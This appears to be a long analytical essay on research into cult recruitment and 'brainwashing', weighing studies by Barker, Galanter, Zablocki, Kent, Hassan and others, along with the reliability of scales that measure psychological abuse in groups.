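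Barker's test has a gap. Her definition concerns how a person decides, but the joining rate measures only what people did. If ninety guests out of a hundred go home, that shows those ninety could refuse, but not that the other ten reflected, remembered and imagined before they said yes. Hosts who leave no time for reflection make the first part of her definition harder to meet.

The definition also does not require a person to know what he is choosing. According to Sexton, 18% of American members admitted that they had not realised they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined it. Such a person may have used his judgment and still not have agreed to become a Unificationist. Barker placed the truth "considerably nearer the rational-choice pole" than the pole of irresistible brainwashing, which leaves room for such cases and for a good deal of pressure. She has also written that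 she was never much impressed by rational choice as a theory of behaviour.

### The one in ten who joined

A weaker version of the claim is that the weekend is irresistible only to a susceptible minority. The joining rate cannot rule this out, because 10% of guests would join if a tenth of them were bound to join and the rest were immune.

Barker therefore compared the joiners with the guests who did not join, and both groups with people of similar age and background who had nothing to do with the church. The joiners were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and many were looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. She did not find that they were weak or unusually suggestible. Barker (2018), in *The Unification Church*, adds that the church's teaching attracted a considerable number of them, which outsiders had often ignored.

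Sexton reports some less expected results. Many joiners had happy family backgrounds but tended to have gone through a dip in happiness and self-confidence at a later age than most people do. The question that best separated members from everyone else was about their ideals when they met the church. Members favoured the answer "'Something' but did not know what" over answers such as success in a career. On many measures, British members had more in common with the British outsiders than with European or American members.

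Young adults who want something but cannot name it seem easier to recruit than people with a settled plan, as the moderate version predicts. They are not ill, and they may not be suggestible in the psychologist's sense.

Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update Cults* also reports that no particular psychiatric profile goes with joining, because groups, like good sales organisations, adjust their pitch to each prospect. If so, this complicates Barker's result, since one recruit might respond to flattery and another to guilt, and a comparison of averages could miss both. But it doesn't establish that the pitch is irresistible to susceptible people unless somebody can identify them before the weekend begins, because otherwise the only evidence that they were susceptible is that they joined.

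Barker holds fellow sociologists to the same standard. She cites one team that explained joining by the search for family, security, adventure and attention, along with idealism, adolescent rebellion, dead-end jobs and a couple of other reasons. She remarks that after reading such work, one could wonder why not all young adults are members.

### Galanter's three weeks

At about the same time, the American psychiatrist Marc Galanter studied people in a longer programme run by the same church, a 21-day sequence of workshops. He gave them psychological tests at several points during the programme (Galanter, 1980, *Psychological induction into the large-group*). Barker says he studied 104 people and calls the results remarkably similar to hers.

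After the first two days, 71% dropped out. The 29% who stayed felt closer to the group and accepted more of its beliefs than those who had left. Only 9% eventually joined. By then, the joiners were no more convinced of the church's beliefs than the late dropouts and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker personal ties outside it.

Galanter's result suggests that two guests could finish the workshops equally persuaded, and that the one with a girlfriend and friends at home would leave. If indoctrination alone had produced the conversions, we would expect the joiners to have believed more than the people who went home. What a person stands to lose may therefore affect whether they join a group, as well as how hard it is to leave later.

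If the percentages refer to all 104 people, only about nine joined and about 21 dropped out late. A comparison between groups this small can easily miss a real difference in belief. The difference in outside ties would be more convincing if other researchers had found it too. The overall joining rate is better supported because Barker found almost the same rate in a sample ten times as large.

### What a low joining rate can prove

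Writers on ICSA's side of the dispute reply that 4% is remarkably high. They say that only about 1% of the people at one of the evangelist Billy Graham's revival meetings answer his call to come forward, and that those people then go home to their jobs and families. The Unification Church was turning 4% of its guests into full-time missionaries. They add that no responsible advocate ever claimed that mind control works on everybody, and that it can be real even if it fails on most people.

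This reply has some force, but accepting it means giving up the strong version of mind control as an account of recruitment. Methods that fail on most people don't overpower people regardless of who they are. The same writers also say that mind control should be defined by its conditions, not its results. Under that definition, Barker's 90% wouldn't count against the idea, but they couldn't use the 4% as evidence for it either.

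A revival meeting isn't a very good comparison either, because its audience probably differed from the guests at the church's weekend before anyone spoke to them. Many people in the stadium are presumably Christians already, with no need to come forward, and others have come along with a friend. The weekend guests had agreed to spend two days hearing about an unfamiliar group.

If 1,000 people attend a recruitment weekend and 100 of them join, the weekend was not irresistible. All 1,000 would have joined if it had made joining certain, and even a technique that worked on nine people in ten would have produced about 900 members.

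Measuring the weekend's effect is harder because it also requires knowing how many of the same 1,000 people would have joined without it, perhaps after an ordinary evening talk. The effect is the difference between the two numbers. Here are three invented possibilities.

| Would have joined without the weekend | Joined after the weekend | Joined because of the weekend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
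| 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 90 | 100 | 10 |

All three rows fit a joining rate of 10%, but the weekend multiplies recruitment by a hundred in the top row and adds very little in the bottom one. A researcher would need a comparison group to tell them apart, ideally created by assigning all applicants at random to the weekend or the talk. Neither study had such a group. Barker's outsiders helped her find out what kind of person joined, but they had never applied to a workshop, so they cannot show what her guests would have done without it. Barker considered the shortage of control groups perhaps the most serious criticism of research in the field.

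Both sides have therefore read too much into the figures by taking a rate of 10% to show that the weekend was weak, or a rate of 4% after two years to show that it was powerful. Even the top row of the table would not prove that anyone had lost the power to choose. An inspiring teacher might multiply the number of students who take up ancient Greek by a hundred without overpowering them.

### Whom each side counted

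Barker counted only people who had already agreed to attend a workshop. According to the summary of her book quoted by Wikipedia, fewer than one in 200 people who visited a centre were still in the movement two years later, compared with about one in 25 workshop guests. If nearly all the lasting members had attended a workshop, these figures imply that fewer than one in eight visitors went on to attend one.

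This self-selection strengthens the case against an irresistible technique, because the guests were more interested than the average visitor and nine in ten still said no. But for the same reason, the 10% who joined are a poor guide to how a randomly chosen person would respond to a weekend.

A count that starts at the workshop also leaves out what happened before it. Scharff's *Autobiography of a Former Moonie*, an account on ICSA's site, describes recruitment as a series of steps: a first contact, some small commitments, the workshop, and then an agreement to stay on in an isolated community. A guest might already have felt that he owed his new friends something by the time he arrived for the weekend workshop. But each step also gave him a chance to stop, and most people stopped at one of them.

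London may also have been a mild case. The picture of brainwashing that frightened American parents came largely from the church's camp at Boonville, California, where recruiters were unusually systematic and effective. Some English members thought American members were fanatics. Galanter's results suggest that joining rates were also low outside Britain, but they do not show what happened at the most intensive camps.

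A more serious problem with Singer's sample is how its members had left their groups. About 75% of the people in her discussion groups had left through conservatorships, in which a court gives a family temporary power over an adult, and most had seen deprogrammers as they left. In a later survey by Conway and colleagues, 70% of the former members had gone through deprogramming and 44% came from the Unification Church. Barker reports that, in study after study, people who left on their own condemned their old groups much less than people who had been deprogrammed. She also notes that psychologists and psychiatrists tended to accept the brainwashing thesis and sociologists tended to reject it, with exceptions on both sides. This split is unsurprising because clinicians mostly meet people who are in trouble.

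According to Melton, Lewis and Bromley (1987) compared former members by how they had left and found far more symptoms among those who had been forcibly deprogrammed. They did not find the link that Conway and Siegelman had claimed between more time in a group and more symptoms. Melton blames the deprogramming for the symptoms. That is possible, but families may also have intervened in the worst cases, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Either way, Jack and the woman who drove 65 miles do not represent everyone who leaves a cult.

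In her 1995 presidential address to the Society for the Scientific Study of Religion, Barker admitted that several scholars on her side had reacted to one-sided attacks on the movements by selecting evidence in an unbalanced way themselves, sometimes unconsciously. Some had withheld unfavourable information because they feared others would use it to justify deprogramming. Writers on ICSA's side have made a similar concession about the benefits members find in these groups.

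Her admission gives little reason to doubt the joining rates. A count of who joined and who went home is difficult to slant, Galanter independently got nearly the same answer, and her critics themselves rely on her numbers. The admission matters much more for descriptions of life inside the groups, where a researcher has to decide which incidents to report. Those descriptions are also most of the evidence about the few people who joined and stayed.

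## Why do some members stay and obey?

Barker's workshop figures show that most guests could refuse the Unification Church, but they don't explain why a few people stay in such groups for years and do whatever the leaders ask. The American sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought researchers had neglected leaving. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), he proposed using the idea of brainwashing to study why members find it hard to leave, though he treated it as only one of several possible reasons. He set out the full theory in *Misunderstanding Cults* (2001), which he edited with Thomas Robbins. Zablocki (2005) reprinted it in ICSA's *Cultic Studies Review* with a long reply to his main critic. He kept the word "brainwashing", which Lifton and Schein had rejected, but said he would accept another label if scholars could agree on one.

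In Zablocki's account, the Chinese authorities used force to obtain prisoners and thought reform to keep them. Cults obtain members through a leader's charisma, and some then use similar methods on existing members. Zablocki assumes that leaders can attract enough recruits, so the number of guests who decline to join doesn't matter to his theory. He also considers turnover figures irrelevant, because a group can lose many members and still keep a stable, committed core. This is reasonable, but it excludes the best numbers in the field, so the theory needs other evidence.

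### How a member becomes a deployable agent

According to Zablocki, the process is meant to produce "deployable agents", a term he takes from the sociology of organisations. A deployable agent uncritically obeys orders that he believes have the leader's special authority behind them, even against his own interests and when nobody is watching. Zablocki's examples range from ironing and mowing the lawn to smuggling and murder. The test is whether the member now complies, unsupervised, with demands that used to go against his character.

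Zablocki expects to find brainwashing only in groups that are totalist in Lifton's sense, though not in all of them. Some totalist groups have no use for deployable agents, some are uncomfortable with the methods, and some have never discovered them. In its pure form, brainwashing follows the twelve steps that Lifton found in cases like Dr. Vincent's. Zablocki counts an attempt as brainwashing whether or not it works, so an observer can identify it from what the leaders do.

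The process has three phases, similar to Schein's unfreezing, changing and refreezing. During *stripping*, the group attacks the member's old convictions and relationships until he craves new ones and depends on the group to supply them. During *identification*, he imitates the group's convictions and gets used to relying on it for excitement and comfort, although he can still imagine living some other way. During *symbolic death and rebirth*, he comes to regard the new convictions as his own and takes pride in them, and he often feels he has come out of a tunnel.

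The member undergoes two changes during this process. One is *hyper credulity*, a readiness to accept whatever the leader currently teaches. Ordinary converts hold on to their new beliefs, so a convert to pacifism would resist a call to arms. A hyper-credulous member would take up the new doctrine with the same conviction he had given the old one. The other change is *relational enmeshment*, in which a member's self-esteem comes to depend on belonging. An enmeshed member has few ties outside the group, feels much the same about one fellow member as about another, and is reluctant to loosen his ties to any of them. Each change encourages the other. Giving up old convictions is painful, so the member looks for comfort from people who have been through it too, and as he gets closer to them he has more to lose by doubting.

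The result is a sharp rise in *exit costs*, meaning everything a member believes he would lose by leaving. Zablocki measures them by the smallest bribe that would get the person to go, so someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would want $1,000,000. After the process, he argues, the thought of separation causes panic or terror, and this "closes the trap for all but the most highly motivated individuals". Obedience then makes sense to the member because he cannot bear to leave and will do nearly anything to be allowed to stay, even kill himself in some cases. Hyper credulity makes it easier to obey because he accepts the leader's reasons for what is demanded.

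Dread of expulsion is a good explanation of why people obey a leader who can find out what they did, but a weaker one when nobody is watching, because a member who expects to get away with disobeying can do so and stay. Zablocki explains unwatched obedience through the rebirth phase, by the end of which the member's commitment no longer depends directly on fear of separation. A study that found only that members dread expulsion would therefore support half of his theory.

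### When the process is worth its cost

Surveillance is expensive, especially when members travel, and it takes resources from a group's other goals. Zablocki therefore adds an economic condition. Keeping the programme makes sense only if the group saves more on surveillance, because its members obey without being watched, than the programme costs to run.

Suppose a group sends 40 members to raise money in distant cities, and posts ten supervisors to make sure they keep working and hand over what they collect. Each supervisor could otherwise raise $2,000 a month, so surveillance costs the group $20,000 a month. After the programme, the group needs only two supervisors, who cost it $4,000, so the saving, *S*, is $16,000. The programme needs four full-time trainers, who together could have raised $8,000, and members' hours of confession and study cost another $4,000 in lost fundraising. The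 programme's cost, *C*, is therefore $12,000, and the group gains $4,000 a month.

Now suppose the 40 members live and work on one farm, where everybody can see everybody else, so two supervisors were enough from the start. Even if the programme made both unnecessary, *S* would be only $4,000. With the same *C* of $12,000, the group would lose $8,000 a month.

Zablocki therefore expects the process to be more common in groups that would otherwise have to spend a lot on watching people. Researchers could check this by ranking groups from low to high on each quantity, which is all the precision he asks for. But rankings would not show that *S* is greater than *C* in any particular group, because that comparison needs a common unit such as money or hours.

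The condition also assumes that leaders take the programme's drawbacks into account, but Zablocki thinks the methods come to them "fairly intuitively". A leader who enjoys humiliating people, or who sincerely believes that confession saves them, might continue the programme for years even if its drawbacks outweighed its benefits.

### Two proposed tests

Zablocki's simpler test is to measure a member's exit costs before and after the process. If a woman would leave for $10,000 one year but only for $100,000 the next, her exit costs have gone up. For emotional exit costs, he suggests a questionnaire like those psychologists use to measure self-esteem.

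A rise in exit costs would not prove much without a comparison, because they go up for nearly everyone who stays anywhere, including an employee who has made friends at work and built up a pension. Researchers would need to compare members who had gone through the process with others who had spent just as long in the same group without it. The bribe question also doesn't distinguish love from fear. A contented nun and a terrified cult member might both turn down a million dollars, so the questionnaire would need separate questions about dread.

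The other test is who changes their mind first. Zablocki argues that if followers simply agree with their leader, they and the leader will change their attitudes in random order. If they obey uncritically, the leader will always change first and the followers very soon afterwards. The difference should be easiest to see in a group whose doctrine is changing quickly. Suppose a group changes its position on ten questions in a year. If the leader and a given follower were equally likely to change first each time, the leader would be first on all ten only about once in a thousand cases.

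But there is no reason to expect random order in ordinary groups. Voters often follow a party leader, and students a teacher, because they trust that person's judgment or heard the argument from him first. A leader who always moves first clearly has influence, but his followers may still be thinking for themselves. Researchers would learn more from what followers do when he reverses himself without giving a reason. They would also have to ask followers in private, because someone who had stopped believing, like Lifton's pawns, could change his public position as fast as a believer.

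Zablocki said researchers could run both tests, but he gave no results for either. In 2019, Kent and Lindquist's *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology* still urged social scientists to refine the concept and design ways to measure it. Both defend the concept, so they had good reason to mention a successful test.

### Does the theory bring back the loss of free will?

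The psychologist Dick Anthony had already criticised Singer's theory for claiming that cults take away free will, and even Zablocki thought the criticism succeeded. In a passage quoted on CESNUR's site, Anthony and Robbins list other features they find in brainwashing theories, including trance states, impaired thinking and a false self laid over the real one. Anthony also wrote a 103-page critique of Zablocki in *Misunderstanding Cults*.

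As Zablocki quotes him, Anthony argued that any theory of brainwashing has to separate voluntary from involuntary conduct, and that Zablocki had no observable way to do so. He thought Zablocki concealed this problem by avoiding the word "involuntary" while keeping the idea, which he called "tactical ambiguity". As evidence, he pointed out that Zablocki had described exit costs as a barrier to "free religious choice". Zablocki had also compared cult members with battered wives whose ability to make independent decisions had worn down. In a 1971 book about the Bruderhof, a religious commune, he had called thought reform "an involuntary method of changing a person's world view".

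Zablocki replied that he uses "free" as an economist would, to mean that society has not attached a cost to a choice. In his view, all choices are voluntary, and all have constraints, mild or severe. A battered wife may imagine that leaving would be worse for her than it really would be, but some battered wives overcome their fear and leave. Addicts can also quit, though it may take tremendous effort. He said the 1971 remark was about how people arrived, since the prisoners came by force and the Bruderhof's members joined. He also denied that accepting something uncritically means having no will, and gave the example of rolling over, without examining the claim, when his wife tells him at night that he is snoring.

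Zablocki then divided Anthony's chapter into 98 propositions and assessed whether each one disputed the theory, was relevant, and was correct. He found that 27 were relevant and disputed the theory, but judged all 27 to be wrong. He was judging criticisms of his own work, and it shows in the doubtful cases. In one proposition, Anthony asks for evidence that totalist groups lose fewer members than others, preferably along with evidence that members consciously want to leave but have great difficulty doing so. Zablocki rejected it because he considered turnover the wrong measure. He may be right about turnover, but his theory predicts that some people will want to leave and be unable to bring themselves to do it, so Anthony was right to ask for evidence of them.

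Zablocki has the better argument on free will. Leaving can become much harder without becoming impossible, and researchers can try to measure how hard it is without deciding whether the will is free. But Anthony has a point about Zablocki's language, which includes a "trap" and a "no exit" syndrome. Zablocki also says at one point that his theory "demonstrates" that brainwashing works, although elsewhere he says only that it allows researchers to find out whether it happens. Some writers still go further than Zablocki on free will. Kent and Lindquist cite the social psychologist Alexandra Stein, who spent years in a political cult and rejected the idea that members of such groups believe and act of their own free will.

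Anthony also objected that Zablocki had no way to tell brainwashing from an intense religious conversion. Zablocki answered that he considers the process morally neutral, and that only someone who assumes one is bad and the other good needs to tell them apart. This answer is consistent, but Anthony's objection still limits what the theory can be used for. Like Schein's neutral definition, the theory leaves open whether a group that uses the process has wronged anyone. A novice, for example, might ask a revered abbot to break down his old self and be glad of it for the rest of his life.

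The sociologist Janja Lalich, who spent years in a political cult called the Democratic Workers Party, uses the term *bounded choice* for the position between freedom and its loss. Kent and Lindquist quote her as saying that free will in these groups "has not been taken away, but it has been restricted and distorted". Members act within a narrow realm of duty and control, and they remain responsible for what they do. She describes brainwashing as slow and many-layered, and thinks that groups do not typically use it during recruitment.

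The member Zablocki describes knows he could leave but fears the consequences. Lalich's phrase "bounded choice" also fits a member who considers only the choices his duty allows and so hardly thinks of leaving. Both descriptions could fit one person, but they call for different help. Money and a place to stay would make leaving easier, but they would do little for someone who has not thought of it.

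### Scientology's Rehabilitation Project Force

Stephen Kent, a Canadian sociologist, applied the concept to the Rehabilitation Project Force, a programme Scientology used to discipline staff. Like Zablocki, he argued that its purpose was to retain existing members. Kent and Lindquist list his criteria, which required forcible confinement and physical coercion, and added degradation and maltreatment, intense study of doctrine, forced confessions, and personal "success" stories.

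These criteria are stricter than Zablocki's, which do not include confinement. If Kent described the programme correctly, it has more in common with the Chinese prisons than with a group whose members could walk out. The programme is therefore poor evidence on whether exit costs alone can keep people from leaving.

Another sociologist, Lorne Dawson, replied that Kent's work was "designed to encourage and facilitate" legal restrictions on minority religions. He also accused Kent of relying on former members without checking their accounts against other kinds of evidence. Dawson said he had no access to Kent's materials and could not tell whether the factual claims were true, but that their truth was in some respects irrelevant. Kent answered that he had used nine types of source and that none of the former members he interviewed had gone through deprogramming or exit counselling.

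Kent and Lindquist conclude that Dawson replaced evidence with politics. Kent is judging his own dispute, but he is right on this point, because whether Scientology confined people matters much more than why Kent wanted to know. Dawson's complaint about the sources is harder to dismiss. By Kent's own description, seven of the nine types of source carried information from former members: court decisions, affidavits, interviews, internet postings, books, magazines and newspapers. The same person's story can appear in several of these. The other two types were Scientology's own publications and internal documents, and one current Scientologist. The documents are the most valuable check because the organisation's critics did not write them.

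Better sources would still not show what the programme did to people's minds. The sociologist David Bromley complained that writers use "brainwashing" for a group's structure, a process, the leaders' intentions and the effect on members, without saying which they mean. Kent and Lindquist accept that a programme can exist and fail to change the people in it. Kent's evidence is about what the organisation did. Showing how this affected members would require something like Zablocki's comparison of exit costs.

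### Amy's path to a hijacking

The best-documented case in this literature of someone becoming extremely obedient is that of a woman Barker calls Amy. Barker had known her for ten years when she wrote about her. Amy was well educated, in her early twenties and from a privileged family, and she went to prison for her part in an attempted plane hijacking.

Amy first met the group when she answered an advertisement for its yoga classes. It also provided disaster relief and ran schools for orphans. Amy wanted to improve the world and get away from an overbearing father, so she took more classes and then moved in. Full members were celibate, and if two people became close, leaders might send them to different parts of the world. She lost touch with her family and old friends. When she expressed doubts, other members told her not to intellectualise and to meditate more. She came to believe that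 the group's guru, who almost certainly did not know she existed, spoke to her in dreams.

Amy went to a training centre in a remote part of South America, hoping to advance spiritually. The trainer made his students fast, dance and chant for long periods with little sleep. Amy also suffered sexual abuse, under the pretext that it would teach her detachment. "In the end, I just didn't feel," she told Barker. The trainer encouraged one young woman to kill herself as a revolutionary gesture and wrote leaflets for it. An older trainee then proposed hijacking a plane to draw attention to the cause. The plane would land behind the Iron Curtain, the team leader would kill herself on the runway, and Amy would pose as an innocent bystander and write a report. Amy carried a flammable liquid aboard in a juice bottle. The plan failed shortly after take-off, and Amy received a six-month sentence for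 aiding and abetting.

Just before the hijacking, a member who ranked above Amy told her not to take part, but she felt she had "gone too far to stop". Barker compares her to a bride who went through with her wedding because her mother had made the arrangements and the presents had arrived. Stopping had become harder with each step, as Zablocki would expect, but a deployable agent would be expected to follow the order. Amy also admitted that she wanted her moment of glory. Barker concludes that a part of her, however diminished, was still collaborating, and warns against assuming that Amy had no choice because she took part.

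Amy and the other trainees had limits too, and refused when the trainer suggested throwing a troublesome member into a fire. Barker has met others who obeyed terrible orders and then balked at something that seems minor to outsiders. One man beat members of his group, including his own brother, when his guru told him to. When the guru later forbade him to wear a pair of sandals because God disliked them, the man decided the guru was being ridiculous, and he left soon afterwards.

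Barker does not claim that people can always resist group pressure. Kent and Lindquist quote her later remark that social influences had arguably controlled the mind of a convicted terrorist, possibly Amy, to an "*almost* irresistible and irreversible degree". They overstate the remark when they suggest that it more or less settles the dispute about free will, because Barker italicized "almost" and wrote only that one could argue the point.

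After prison, Amy returned to the movement despite serious misgivings because she felt she had nowhere else to go. In Zablocki's terms, her exit costs were still high after she had lost much of her credulity, so the two do not always change together. She finally escaped with another disillusioned member after they became close.

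## How well can control inside a group be measured?

Amy's detailed history cannot show whether her group controlled its members more than other groups did. To compare groups, researchers have to ask many people the same questions and score the answers. They have built several questionnaires for this since the early 1990s, and most of the people who filled them in had left a group they considered abusive.

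### Three questionnaires

Chambers, Langone and colleagues (1994) introduced the first of these measures in *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale*. Michael Langone edited the journal that published it and directed the American Family Foundation, which later became ICSA. The team collected 112 statements about groups from a survey of experts, from Lifton and other theorists, and from clinical experience. Then 308 former members of 101 groups rated how well each statement described their old group, from 1 (not at all characteristic) to 5 (very characteristic).

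The researchers used factor analysis to find statements whose ratings rose and fell together, and kept 28, seven for each of four themes. Examples are that members must consult leaders about most decisions (*compliance*), that the group threatens outside critics (*exploitation*), that people stay because they are "deceived and manipulated" (*mind control*), and that members believe leaving means death or damnation (*anxious dependency*). Totals can run from 28 to 140. The average was 110.7, well above the 84 from answering "can't say" to everything.

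Some of the statements require respondents to draw the researchers' conclusion for them. One is "The group uses coercive persuasion and mind control", which received an average rating of 4.5. A former member who has read about mind control will probably agree, but his agreement doesn't show what the group did.

Researchers in Spain built a newer scale partly to avoid this problem. In *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale*, Saldaña, Rodríguez-Carballeira and colleagues (2017) object that people understand "mind control" in different ways, and that some statements on the older scale, such as one about seeking political power, do not describe abuse. On the older scale, people also judge the whole group, including things that happened only to others, while on the new one they report how often each thing happened to them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (continually).

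The Spanish team started from a list of 26 abusive strategies that a panel of experts had reviewed. The list has six headings: isolation, control of information, control over personal life, emotional abuse, indoctrination, and the imposition of a single authority. Rodríguez-Carballeira (2015) conceded that researchers had no strong consensus about what defines this kind of abuse. Four researchers wrote 92 statements, tried them on 17 people at a workshop for former members, and eventually kept 31 for the scale. They then gave it to 138 former members of 66 groups, mainly in the United States, Canada and Britain.

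These people reported the imposition of authority most often (3.78 out of 4 on average) and isolation least often (2.51). The experts had considered authority the least severe of the six and isolation one of the most severe. Two people with the same total score may therefore have had very different experiences.

Steven Hassan's BITE model began in 1988 as a checklist. The letters stand for control of behaviour, information, thought and emotion, and the items range from dictating hairstyles to permitting torture and murder. In his dissertation, *The BITE Model of Authoritarian Control*, Hassan (2021) turned the checklist into 132 statements that people rate from 1 (never) to 6 (always). Examples from the four parts are "I was kept so busy that I had little time alone to think", "Spying on other members was encouraged", "Asking critical questions was viewed as rebellious" and "I was afraid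 of being shunned by family and friends". He recruited 1,044 people in less than two weeks.

### Consistent answers and true ones

Researchers usually judge the reliability of such scales by Cronbach's alpha, which normally falls between 0 and 1 and is high when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. Alpha was 0.81 for the Group Psychological Abuse Scale and 0.94 for the Spanish scale. For the BITE survey, Hassan's table gives 0.98, though his text also gives 0.93. All of these are good by the usual standards.

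Alpha also depends on how long a questionnaire is. If *k* items have an average correlation of *r* with one another, its standardised form is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the average correlation between items is 0.29, a seven-item scale has an alpha of 0.74 and a 132-item scale has an alpha of 0.98. The length of Hassan's survey therefore has a lot to do with its very high alpha. The formula for alpha implies an average correlation of about 0.34 on the Spanish scale and 0.13 on the oldest one.

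A high alpha does not show that the answers are true, either. Someone angry with a group might rate everything about it harshly, and those answers would be very consistent.

The studies also differ on how many kinds of control there are. Chambers and colleagues found four. The Spanish team found a single factor, which accounted for 46% of the variation in answers. Hassan also settled on one, which accounted for 35%, and called it "authoritarian control". If he is right, the four BITE categories are useful for organising a checklist but do not measure four separate things.

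But the number of components partly depends on the rule a researcher uses. Chambers and colleagues kept every component with an eigenvalue above 3, meaning those that accounted for more variation than three average items. Hassan's first four components had eigenvalues of 46.3, 9.1, 6.5 and 3.3, so their rule would have kept all four, though these might not match the four categories of his BITE model. He instead relied on a graph of the eigenvalues and dismissed every component after the first as noise.

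A single strong factor may appear because controlling groups use all these methods together, as Lifton thought. But a general dislike of the group would also raise every rating, and factor analysis cannot distinguish the two explanations.

### Distress after leaving

If these scales measure something harmful, people with higher scores should be worse off. Saldaña and colleagues tested this by giving 127 of their respondents a standard checklist of 90 psychological symptoms and a self-esteem questionnaire.

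The former members were much more distressed than a sample of people who were not psychiatric patients. Their overall symptoms were 1.43 standard deviations higher, their depression was 1.53 higher, and their self-esteem was 1.06 lower. Psychologists generally consider a difference of more than 0.8 large. But the former members' average symptom score was 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most of them were probably not in extreme distress.

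But the people who reported more abuse were no more distressed than those who reported less. Abuse scores had a correlation of −0.06 with overall symptoms and 0.08 with self-esteem, neither statistically different from zero. The researchers suggest that distress may stop rising once abuse passes a certain level, and nearly everyone in the sample had a high abuse score. They also point out that the respondents had left their groups twelve years earlier on average, so other things could have affected how they felt. Both explanations are reasonable, but this study cannot test them.

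The comparison with the general population has its own problems. About 31% of the respondents had received psychotherapy before they joined, so some of their distress may predate their membership. Another 42% were in therapy when they answered (the two groups may overlap), and a sample with that many patients would show more distress than a non-patient sample, whatever the cause.

The abuse scores did differ between people who had sought counselling after leaving and those who had not. The first group averaged 95 out of 124 and the second 79, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. People who were treated worse may have been more likely to seek help, and counselling may also have taught those who received it to describe their treatment as abuse.

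Even a clear link between abuse and distress would not show which part of the experience caused the distress. A woman who loses her friends, job and home when she leaves a group might be miserable because of those losses, even if daily life in the group had suited her. Antelo, Saldaña and Rodríguez-Carballeira (2021) addressed part of this question in *The impact of group psychological abuse on distress* by studying the role of social functioning and resilience.

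### Who answers

None of these teams had a list of everyone who had belonged to a controlling group, so they could not draw a random sample. Chambers and colleagues mailed questionnaires to 375 members of a former members' network and about 200 people on the American Family Foundation's mailing list, and asked educators and organisations to pass on others. The Spanish team found 66% of its respondents through organisations that provide information about abusive groups. Hassan advertised on his own websites and social media accounts and in Reddit forums for former Mormons, Jehovah's Witnesses and Scientologists. These methods are unlikely to reach people who left without much regret, or who never think about their old group.

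The people who take part in these surveys have also changed over time. Langone (2005) compared the survey behind his scale with the earlier one by Conway and colleagues. The respondents in the two later surveys are different again.

| Survey | Respondents | How they left | Time in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conway and colleagues (1986) | 426 people from 48 groups; 44% Unification Church | About 70% deprogrammed | 2.7 years on average |
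| Langone (1992) | 308 people from 101 groups; 5% Unification Church | 13% deprogrammed, 60% without intervention | 6.7 years on average |
| Saldaña and colleagues (2017) | 138 people from 66 groups | 4% deprogrammed, 53% after personal reflection | 12.2 years on average |
| Hassan (2021) | 1,044 people, many from the Jehovah's Witnesses and Mormonism | 40% through disillusionment, 28% after reading information online | 83% for ten years or more |

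Respondents to the 1986 survey came from 48 groups, but five groups supplied 76% of them, and the Unification Church alone supplied 44%, or about 187 people. Their answers are useful evidence about that church, but weak evidence about whether the other 47 groups did the same things. Langone thinks this concentration affected the whole debate, because many critics came to associate cults with the words "Moonie" and "brainwashed". When former Moonies became scarce in the late 1980s, people who had walked out of very different groups took their place, and the critics' views became less uniform.

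Another difficulty with Hassan's sample is that about 71% of respondents grew up in the group. Their answers may accurately describe its control over them, but a child raised as a Jehovah's Witness has no adult goals for the group to replace, so the survey is weak evidence about how groups change adults. Only 4% of respondents said they were current members, and another 14% said they were "somewhat involved".

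### Can researchers trust people who have left?

Some sociologists think that former members are such poor witnesses that researchers should not use their testimony at all. Kent and Swanson (2017), who take the former members' side, trace this view in *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members*, published in ICSA's journal. The German philosopher Max Scheler wrote in 1915 that an apostate affirms his new beliefs mainly as revenge on his old ones, though Scheler did not claim that apostates' accusations were false. In the late 1970s, when deprogramming was common, American sociologists began calling former members' stories "atrocity tales", which they thought people embellished to turn the authorities against their old groups. By the early 1990s Bryan Wilson, a leading sociologist of sects, was urging researchers and courts to avoid such testimony entirely.

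There are good reasons to be careful with former members' accounts. Someone who gave ten years to a group has to explain those years to himself and his family, and it may be easier to say that the group manipulated him than that he made a mistake. In *Cult experience* (1997), a Montana State University thesis, 61 former members of the Church Universal and Triumphant used the Group Psychological Abuse Scale to rate both their first impressions of the church and their present view of it. Their first impressions were not of an abusive group, but their present ratings of abuse were higher. They may have reinterpreted the past after leaving, or learned what the church was like by living in it.

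Saldaña and colleagues found that abuse scores did not differ by how people had left or by whether they had contacted cult-awareness organisations. They take this as evidence against the idea that such contacts bias people's accounts. Only about five respondents had gone through deprogramming, so the study offers weak evidence about its effect. The comparison by contact with organisations includes more people, but the researchers recruited their sample largely through those organisations.

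Wilson's rule still goes too far, because it discards the accounts of the people with the most direct knowledge of life inside these groups. Kent and Swanson say that some researchers rejected former members' accounts even when other sources had confirmed them. They examined two court cases in which former and current members contradicted each other, and concluded that most of what the former members said was credible and that the current members often lied. Two cases chosen by critics cannot establish how often each side tells the truth, but they are a good reason not to treat current members as neutral witnesses.

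Critics also question the independence of the scholars who discount former members. Kent and Lindquist report that some controversial groups have sponsored academic work and hired leading scholars as public relations consultants, and that the scholars sometimes did not disclose the financial arrangements. Experts on both sides have testified in court, and Robbins warned that testifying could become a lucrative career and push people towards more extreme claims. The scales' creators have interests too. Langone ran an organisation that opposed cults, and Hassan counsels people who leave them. A scholar's income and a former member's anger are both reasons to check their evidence, but neither shows that the evidence is wrong.

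Questionnaire items about concrete practices are the best candidates for reliable measurement because they are much easier to check. Two people from the same branch of a group can say whether members had to live together, attend meetings every night or get permission to visit relatives, and the group's written rules may confirm it. It is much harder to check whether members can still think critically or whether they stay because someone has deceived them. The strongest test would be to compare independent answers from people who knew the same branch at the same time, but neither Chambers and colleagues nor the Spanish team report doing this. The Spanish scale and the older one correlate closely (0.80), but the same people filled in both.

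### How high is too high?

Hassan's checklist has no cutoff score. The more criteria a group meets, the more controlling he considers it, but simply counting criteria gives a dress code the same weight as kidnapping. *Responding to Authoritarian Cults and Extreme Exploitations*, published in Psychiatric Times, promotes his model for use by expert witnesses, yet describes undue influence as "a matter of judgment, not measurement".

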